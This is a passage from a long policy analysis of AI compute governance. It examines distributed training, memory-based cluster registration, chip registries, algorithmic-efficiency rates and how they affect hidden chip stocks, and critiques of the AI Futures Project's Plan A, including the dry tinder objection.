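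The developer could instead train a smaller model on more text. But using 10^27 FLOP to train a model the size of Covenant-72B would take about 2,300 trillion tokens. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that even tens of trillions of unique tokens would be more than anyone has yet assembled from the open web. The developer would have to repeat the same text many times, with less benefit each time. So a leader with enough chips for 10^27 FLOP, but only small sites to house them, would end up with a considerably weaker model than that total suggests.

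Some researchers are trying to split the model itself among sites. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next site. As a model gets wider, the arithmetic in each layer grows faster than the data passing between layers, so slow links matter less for large models. The company Pluralis Research compressed the intermediate results by up to 100 times and trained a model with 8 billion parameters.

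*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) goes further by giving each block of layers its own training goal, so a worker can train one block without the rest. On a small language task, the model's loss was 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training. The best result came from simulated workers on one GPU. In other simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time. Toth and Oprisa work for the company developing the method, which is still a long way from training a model as large as Covenant-72B.

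### How far training over the internet could grow

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training over the internet was probably feasible at the scale of frontier models, because developers had not yet combined all the available ways to reduce traffic. It found that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

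Epoch AI doubts that it will happen this decade, because the developers would have to gather so many chips. It considered two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. In 100 days that would come to

2.43 × 10^18 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP,

about the same as GPT-4. The Bitcoin network is worth around $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that spending as much on AI hardware would support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. On this basis it thinks that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years.

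Covenant-72B suggests a slower pace. Its paper came out 15 months after INTELLECT-1's, and the run used eight times as much computation, whereas growth of 20 times a year would have produced an increase of more than 40 times. Epoch AI had estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B ran at roughly 1/300 of the speed of a frontier data centre. The settings that Lidin and colleagues later published imply about 7 × 10^16 useful operations a second, which would be closer to 1/4,000.

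None of this is very reassuring for the lock bargain, because Epoch AI's main doubt is whether small companies and volunteers can collect enough chips, and the leader already owns them. The leader can also choose its sites and pay for good connections between them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites an earlier analysis that found developers could feasibly link 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre and train one model on all of them. A leader with large sites outside the locks, such as exempt supercomputers or data centres awaiting a retrofit, would probably use those first. Small sites would matter most if the agreement had dealt with all the large ones.

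### Registering memory as well as speed

The MIRI draft treaty requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100e. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concluded from a simulation that clusters below that size could together exceed existing training thresholds. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters, so its results for the largest runs are uncertain.

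The draft already prohibited this, because its definition of a cluster covers chips that work together over a network. But an inspector who finds one small site may not be able to prove that it belongs to a larger operation. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds memory to the definition. A cluster would have to register if it had more than 16 H100e of computing speed or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

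This helps because, at 16 bytes per parameter, a site with 1,280 GB can train a complete model of at most 80 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, that model would take about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the 10^24 at which the draft bans training. A developer could train it on more tokens, but with diminishing returns. Splitting a larger model among sites would reduce quality somewhat and require more sites, each of which inspectors might find.

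The change matters most for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed, such as Nvidia's H20. The fourteenth H20 at a site would now trigger registration, instead of the 107th. The treatment of gaming cards is less clear. MIRI's explanation refers to high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards lack, but the definition uses the term "accelerator memory". If that term includes the cards' ordinary memory, the forty-first RTX 5090 would trigger registration. If not, the limit would stay at about 77 cards. The two governments would need to settle this in the text.

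The new limit would not affect most small users. A workstation with a few GPUs falls below it, as does a server with eight H100s, which has 640 GB of memory. A server with eight B200s, like that at a typical Covenant-72B site, exceeds both the original and new limits, with about 18 H100e and 1,440 GB. Such a site would have had to register even under the original rule, so the run is not an example of training below the limit.

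Inspectors can only enforce a memory limit on chips they know about, so MIRI also relies on **chip registries**. Because distributed training is less efficient, it needs more chips for the same result, and a registry that covers most chips makes the extra chips harder to obtain. Registries could also include location checks. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. If many chips stopped replying, the authorities would know something was wrong.

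Older chips, which are the most likely to be outside the locks, may lack the features for this. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups but only moderately effective against states. It rates the memory limit as moderately effective against both. In the lock bargain, the party to worry about is a state that also keeps many of the records.

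Monitoring what computers do is a poor substitute for knowing where the chips are. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has identified AI training in cooperative data centres with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But accuracy falls when a training run is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it.

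Short-notice inspections would help, but probably not at the rate usual in arms control. The MIRI paper cites American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities, at 18 a year. That rate would cover very little of a network with hundreds of sites unless informants or intelligence agencies told inspectors where to look.

### Whether AI compute can be governed separately

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks this whole approach starts from a mistake. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that AI is an outgrowth of computing in general, so there is no clear line between governing one and governing the other, and effective control of AI would have to extend to data, chips, networks, cloud services and software. He expects such control to harm free expression and competition, and warns that some proposals would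 concentrate power to an extraordinary degree. His later paper, *It's just distributed computing*, describes AI as a general function of distributed computing that has existed in primitive forms since the 1950s.

Covenant-72B somewhat supports his argument. When large models needed enormous data centres, a government could regulate a few buildings and ignore everyone else. Once developers can combine smaller sites over the internet, the rules have to cover those sites too. MIRI added its memory limit only five months after publishing the draft treaty. The draft's ban on efficiency research goes beyond hardware and restricts what people may study and publish.

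MIRI's proposals contain a reply to Mueller, though it isn't addressed to him. They regulate large collections of specialised chips and try to leave other computing alone. The designers set the thresholds so that ordinary individuals would never break the rules by accident. AI chips are also rare, at about one in 400,000 chips produced, according to Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance*. The MIRI paper also considered limiting internet speeds and monitoring traffic, but recommended neither because it judged that speed limits would place an extreme burden on the public and that traffic monitoring would be very ineffective. Mueller's argument predicts these kinds of control, so rejecting them counts in MIRI's favour.

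Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian control, but they consider that risk smaller than it is on the current path. That judgement depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence would be, so a reader who finds the danger remote has little reason to agree.

MIRI seems right that governments can draw a usable line around AI hardware today. Mueller's objection is stronger as a prediction about where the line will go, because each technique that makes small sites more useful adds pressure to lower it. This pressure is less of a problem for the lock bargain than for a worldwide ban on training, because the rival needs a reliable estimate of how much computing capacity the leader could assemble, and that estimate can include an allowance for chips in homes and small offices without requiring their owners to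 register. A larger allowance makes the leader's promise less valuable to the rival, but it spares the public much inspection.

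## How algorithmic efficiency raises the value of unlocked compute

The calculations in earlier sections assumed that the number of operations needed to train a given capability stays fixed. Better methods lower that number every year. If it fell by a factor of six in a year, 375,000 unlocked H100e could then train what would have taken 2.25 million with the old methods, even if inspectors had missed no new chips.

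### What GPT-2 costs to reproduce

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, is a useful benchmark because programmers have competed to match it as cheaply as possible. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a small open program for training language models, and compares the models it produces with GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests. Willison (2025) described the first version of nanochat, and Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures for 2019 and January 2026.

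| Date | Hardware and time | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 32 Google TPU v3 chips, 168 hours | $43,000 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100s, 12 hours | $290 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100s, 3 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 H100s, 2 hours | $48 |

Karpathy puts the fall between 2019 and January 2026 at 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. Some of that came from cheaper and faster hardware, which doesn't increase what a fixed stock of unlocked chips can do. The original run used 5,376 chip-hours on TPU v3s, and the 2026 run used 24 on H100s, which have about eight times the peak speed. The operations available to each run therefore fell roughly 28-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. This figure is rough because the two runs may have used different shares of peak speed, but it suggests that better methods supplied only about half of the improvement on a log scale.

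The March run used a different training dataset, so "better methods" must include better training text. Better automated researchers may soon contribute too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, mentions that automated research has already produced speedups in nanochat. It suggests using a related contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, to compare the contributions of AI agents with those of people.

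### Estimates of the yearly gain

One small model is weak evidence for a general rate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 230 language models to estimate how quickly the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy had fallen. An Epoch AI paper from December 2025 instead used a combined score on many tests. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft treaty, measured how quickly developers reach a known score with less compute than the first model to reach it.

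Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* sets these estimates beside several others and adds its author's own guess:

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute a year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Mostly pre-training compute, distilled models excluded | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
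| Epoch AI author's guess | All training compute | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, median | Least compute for a known test score, 2023–2025 | 16 times | see below |
| Scher, weighted average | The same | 57 times | see below |

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or reason through problems. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which can save a great deal of compute. Scher includes distilled models because a developer who is catching up will normally use whatever models exist. His approach therefore suits the case of someone with unlocked chips who wants a capability others already have, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve if nobody had any more compute.

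His method is noisy, though. He divides models into bands by test score, finds the model that reached each band with the least training compute over time, and fits a line. The yearly factors ranged from 2 to almost 30,000 across bands. Because the method keeps only the models with the lowest training compute, an underestimate for one model can set a whole trend. Newer models may also have had more training for the tests, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they do more computation each time someone uses them. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200, which is lower than his 57-fold average.

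Scher predicted that the training compute needed for one capability level would fall 20-fold over a year. A critic who called the method unreliable predicted a fall of about 13-fold, so the two disagreed less than expected about the near future. The critic still thought that this measure would overstate real progress.

The lower estimates have problems of their own. Epoch AI's main method estimates the relationship between compute and capability from only 12 Llama models. Parker Whitfill argues that an earlier method of this kind may overstate the growth rate by as much as nine times, because it assumes that every laboratory has equally good software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times between six and eight months. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because one concerns pre-training, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief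 executive, and the third comes from the price of running models.

### How long a small residual has to wait

Suppose a capability needs *R* times as much compute as the unlocked chips can supply in a training run of acceptable length. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, after *t* years it is *R*/*g*^*t* times what the chips can supply. They have enough when that equals one, so

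*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

About 2,900 H100e running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed perform 10^25 FLOP. The placeholder for a dangerous model is 10^27 FLOP, so *R* is 100 for that residual. The 375,000 H100e in the first example could reach 10^27 FLOP in 77 days without any gain in algorithmic efficiency. For that larger stock, *R* would be 100 only if a capability needed about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP.

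| Yearly fall in requirements (*g*) | Wait if *R* = 10 | Wait if *R* = 100 | Wait if *R* = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times (assumed slow rate) | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 17.0 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The first column of waits also shows how much time inspectors gain by finding nine-tenths of the unlocked chips. At a rate of 3, this delays the capability by about two years. At 16, it delays it by ten months. Better counting still helps at the faster rates, but the two governments would have to keep finding chips just to offset the gains in efficiency.

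Chips also wear out while their owner waits, which matters mainly when methods are improving slowly. If 90% survive each year, as in the earlier example, the effective yearly factor is 0.9*g*. For *R* = 100, the wait grows from 4.2 to 4.6 years when *g* = 3, and from 11.4 to 15.3 years when *g* = 1.5.

An owner can also shorten the wait by accepting a longer run. Doubling the run's length halves *R*, which shortens the wait by seven and a half months at a rate of 3. But training then takes longer, and a run that starts earlier uses older methods. Waiting and training together take the least time when the run lasts 1/ln *g* years, which is about 11 months at a rate of 3 and 4 months at 16.

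All of this treats *g* as one number that applies equally to everyone. There are good reasons to doubt that.

### Gains that depend on the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the historical gains to particular inventions. They define an improvement's compute-equivalent gain as a function *f*(*C*), where the new method needs *C*/*f*(*C*) operations to match the old method's performance with *C*. Small and large developers benefit equally if *f* is constant, but a small developer gets less from the same idea if *f* rises with *C*.

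They first removed modern components from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains suggested a 21.7-fold improvement over a pre-transformer design, but combining the components produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding other studies' estimates for better training text and other untested changes still left the total gain for small runs under 100-fold. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the same period.

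Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared models of different sizes. The older design, called an LSTM, reads text one piece at a time, whereas the transformer, introduced in 2017, can relate all the pieces of a passage at once. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a modest level of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one. Extended to the size of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their results break down as follows:

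| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
| --- | --- |
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the total on a log scale, so much of what looks like steady invention may be developers spending more compute on one very good idea. But Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a factor of about 7, only a fifth of the gains they measured, although Gundlach and colleagues quote a figure of 60 from the same research.

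This matters for unlocked chips because their owner can't keep scaling up. Suppose a developer already had the transformer in 2017 but could never do a run larger than 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, later discoveries would have multiplied that developer's effective compute by 3.7 × 2.6, or 9.6, by 2023. That is 1.5 times a year, the slow rate in the waiting table. Including their uncertain estimates for better text and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the annual rate to about 1.9. The GPT-2 record gave a similar rate of 1.6.

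There are two reasons not to rely heavily on the slow rate. The experiments used no more than about 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 can do in 42 minutes, and Epoch AI describes extending them by five orders of magnitude as heroic. They also cover no methods after 2023 and don't test training data, which may have driven much of the progress since then. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

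A residual is not necessarily small by this standard, either. In 100 days, 2,900 H100e can perform 10^25 FLOP, almost 800 times the compute in Gundlach and colleagues' 2023 example. Their owner would get nearly all the benefit of the transformer. The rival's larger scale would protect it only if the next important methods worked well at 10^27 FLOP and poorly at 10^25, and nobody knows whether they will.

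### Research with too few chips

Finding better methods takes compute as well. An idea that helps only in large runs may look useless in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use. Ideas also commonly look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on this point. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever algorithms of recent years would not exist if computing had stayed expensive, because researchers found them by trial and error.

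If this is right, a leader that broke the lock bargain would see its progress slow as soon as its main fleet stopped, but it would have had that fleet for research until then. Suppose the requirement is 100 times what the residual can supply (*R* = 100), and methods improve sixfold a year while the agreement holds. After two years *R* has fallen to 2.8. If the leader then breaks the agreement and progress drops to the slow rate of 1.5 times a year, it needs another two and a half years to reach the threshold, compared with 11.4 years if it had broken the agreement at the start. A leader that obeys every rule can therefore bring its unlocked chips closer to the threshold by doing useful research on the locked ones.

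The leader could also use results from elsewhere, since the rival and the rest of the world would go on computing and some of their results would be published or leak. It would also keep AI models that can help with research. Epoch AI discusses whether such models could set off a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better AI finds better methods, which produce still better AI. In the standard model, this happens if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency. Estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, and most ignore the possibility that past gains came from larger training runs. The author thinks a compute shortage would probably prevent the most extreme version, but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in one year. At that rate, an *R* of 100 would last less than five months.

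### Starting from a finished model

The waiting time applies to an owner who starts from nothing, but a leader still has its own models when the locks engage. Developers who release their models' parameters give everyone else the same head start, and they can't undo the release. An owner who can copy a model doesn't have to wait for the capabilities it already has, and is limited only by how many copies the chips can run.

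A finished model also reduces the compute needed to train others. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That saving cuts *R* by a factor of 33, as much as waiting 3.2 years at a rate of 3. Distillation requires an existing teacher, so it spreads a capability without creating a new one. Under the lock bargain, the leader could train the teacher on the locked fleet and make small versions for its unlocked chips, perhaps while everyone was still obeying the agreement.

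Post-training can add capabilities that the original model lacked. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a single post-training improvement usually helps a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Early reasoning models gained roughly as much on some tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, an improvement worth a factor of 30 saves about three years.

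Scher compares two models from Alibaba that show how much the combination can achieve. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute, and did better on most tests. Its training took roughly 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which 230 H100e could perform in 100 days. However, the newer model wrote much longer answers and cost more to run. A state with few chips might be able to train such a model but still struggle to use it widely.

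But running models is also becoming more efficient. One estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is that efficiency roughly triples each year, excluding the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. At that rate, the 375,000 H100e that could run 47,000 copies of a model at the start of the agreement might do the work of 141,000 copies a year later.

### Wider access and better performance

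*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling compute requirements. The *access effect* is that training a model to a given capability becomes cheaper, so more people can do it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys a better model. Developers with the largest budgets also benefit from this, so they normally stay ahead and discover new capabilities first.

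The absolute test measures the access effect. A residual that is too small for a dangerous capability this year may be enough in three years without growing, even if the rival has a larger fleet. The performance effect bears on the relative test. If better methods triple the value of every chip, the leader's 3.75 unlocked units in the first example are still worth a quarter of the rival's 15. So a rival could correctly conclude that the balance of power had not changed, even as the leader became able to develop a weapon.

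The one-quarter figure holds only if both sides have the same methods, and a state that leads in AI may well have better ones. To make up a fourfold shortage of compute, the leader's methods would have to be ln 4/ln *g* years ahead, where *g* is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. That is 15 months if *g* is 3, 9 months if it is 6, and 6 months if it is 16. Leads of this length are plausible, so the rival has to compare what the two fleets can achieve as well as their speed. Spying and published research would shorten the lead over time.

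Pilz and colleagues also consider how performance ceilings on some tasks might weaken the largest developers' usual advantage. Once a model is near the ceiling, more compute adds very little. If finding flaws in a particular military network had such a ceiling, a leader with a few thousand unlocked chips might do it nearly as well as a rival with millions. But the rival could use its additional chips to find and repair the flaws first. Pilz and colleagues think this defence could work in cybersecurity but might fail in biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage. They therefore expect that controlling the biggest users will reduce the worst risks only for a time.

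### Why Plan A expects a secret project to be slow

The AI Futures Project forecasts that Plan A's secret Chinese project, with 500,000 H100e, would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which looks surprising compared with the waiting table. One of the plan's authors explained in an online discussion that compute drives most progress, and that the declared projects would have about 200 million H100e in 2029, with roughly half used for AI research. That half is 200 times the secret project's stock.

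With *R* = 200, the secret project could match what the declared researchers did in 2029 after 4.8 years if the compute requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, or after 3 years if it falls by a factor of 6. For this to take more than a decade, the requirement must fall by a factor of less than 1.7 a year. The comparison is crude, since matching an earlier level of research is not the same as gaining a decisive advantage, and the declared projects would have moved on by then. But it shows that the forecast depends on slowing improvement in the methods that reach the secret project to well below most estimates of the recent rate.

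Plan A tries to do that. From about 2030, the two governments halt most progress in algorithms and let AI improve through more compute, because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. If the declared stock grows a hundredfold, a fixed hidden stock shrinks to a hundredth of its former share. If algorithms stop improving, *g* is close to one and the secret project gets no nearer to a fixed capability by waiting.

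The plan assumes that this position will not last for ever. Astral Codex Ten describes a point when ordinary academic hardware could train a dangerous model, so that no agreement could rule out a few hidden machines. Suppose that means 100 H100e running for 100 days. For a model that now needs 10^27 FLOP, *R* is 2,900. The point arrives in 7 years if efficiency triples each year, or in 20 years if it grows 1.5-fold each year. The plan allows for at most a "few decades", and only the slower rate leaves that long. Stopping the improvement entirely might take authoritarian measures, so the plan aims to solve the main safety problems before time runs out.

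### The dry tinder objection

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, argues that Plan A would build up computing stock that could speed up the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent. That stock would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If the agreement collapsed in 2040, the explosion would take less than a day.

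New methods would also accumulate under Plan A, which lets companies keep studying algorithms but requires them to publish what they find. Governments then decide which methods are too dangerous to use. Ten years of this research would yield a 58-fold gain at even the slow rate of 1.5 times a year, and a 59,000-fold gain at 3 times a year. A secret project could get the whole gain at once by using the published methods. A ban on using new methods therefore stops unlocked chips from becoming more useful only if it also keeps those methods from the chips' owner.

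Plan A's protections against a breach include locks that let each country stop the other's chips, and data centres placed where the other side could destroy them. Davidson doubts that a government would detect a breach in time or accept the enormous economic cost of responding.

He adds that unlocked compute creates another problem. Each country keeps some chips in "cold storage", where this threat can't reach them, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. In 2040, while the agreement is working, China has a bit more than half as much compute as the United States. If both sides lost their active data centres, China would have a tenth as much. Carrying out the threat would therefore weaken China's own position, and American leaders would know it.

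Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and advance slowly through better algorithms. He acknowledges that this raises the value of hidden chips much faster, though it leaves less compute for anyone to seize. He suggests better security for research, a preference for algorithms that help only in very large runs, and software tailored so closely to the declared hardware that it works badly on anything else. The preference for large-run algorithms would apply Gundlach and colleagues' finding, since a small residual can't obtain those gains. He favours starting this way mainly because governments could add compute later but would find it very hard to destroy data centres they had already built.

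Davidson had raised the objection on a draft, so the AI Futures Project knew of it before publication. A member of the team later agreed, in a list of research questions, that a version of the plan that limited compute would avoid the problem and be easier to enforce. Another participant in the discussion made the main argument against limiting compute, which is that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give little advantage in Plan A's world of abundant compute but might give a large one in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. One critic thought Davidson's speeds were too high, because some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available. That seems right for the one-day explosion, but a delay of a few weeks would still leave little time to respond.

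Publishing the algorithms has mixed effects on the lock bargain. It removes the leader's advantage in methods, so the rival's larger fleet counts for more in the relative test. But it also lets anyone with unlocked chips, including the leader, use every published improvement, which makes the absolute test harder to pass.

### A new way of learning

Every rate in the waiting table assumes that requirements fall fairly smoothly. Some critics of Plan A expect the main danger to come from a sudden change. In their view, today's language models need a slow round of retraining to learn any deep new skill, and they won't speed up research dramatically until somebody finds a way for them to learn as they work. A few human researchers might discover such a method at an unpredictable time, and all the existing chips would then be available to exploit it. Others reply that current models already have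 enough technical ability to help find the method.

One critic used the human brain to show how far the compute requirement could fall. A common but very uncertain estimate is that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, the speed of one H100. Over 25 years that comes to 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^27 placeholder. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person and ran 100 times faster would have 25 years of experience after three months. A hidden project with 500,000 H100e would have far more compute than that requires. Nobody has such a method, and the brain starts with whatever evolution built into it, so the comparison shows only that the requirement could fall much further.

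One of the plan's authors answered that this possibility supports Plan A's approach. If a better algorithm could make a small project dangerous, governments should restrict research on algorithms and rely on compute, which doesn't spread so easily. This answer works for discoveries made in declared laboratories, but the same critic then asked whether the secret project could make the discovery itself, in which case the restriction would help less. If the discovery takes thousands of large experiments, a project with a quarter of one percent of the world's compute will probably be slow to make it, but if it takes one good idea and a modest test, the rival can infer very little from the size of the hidden stock about how much time it has.
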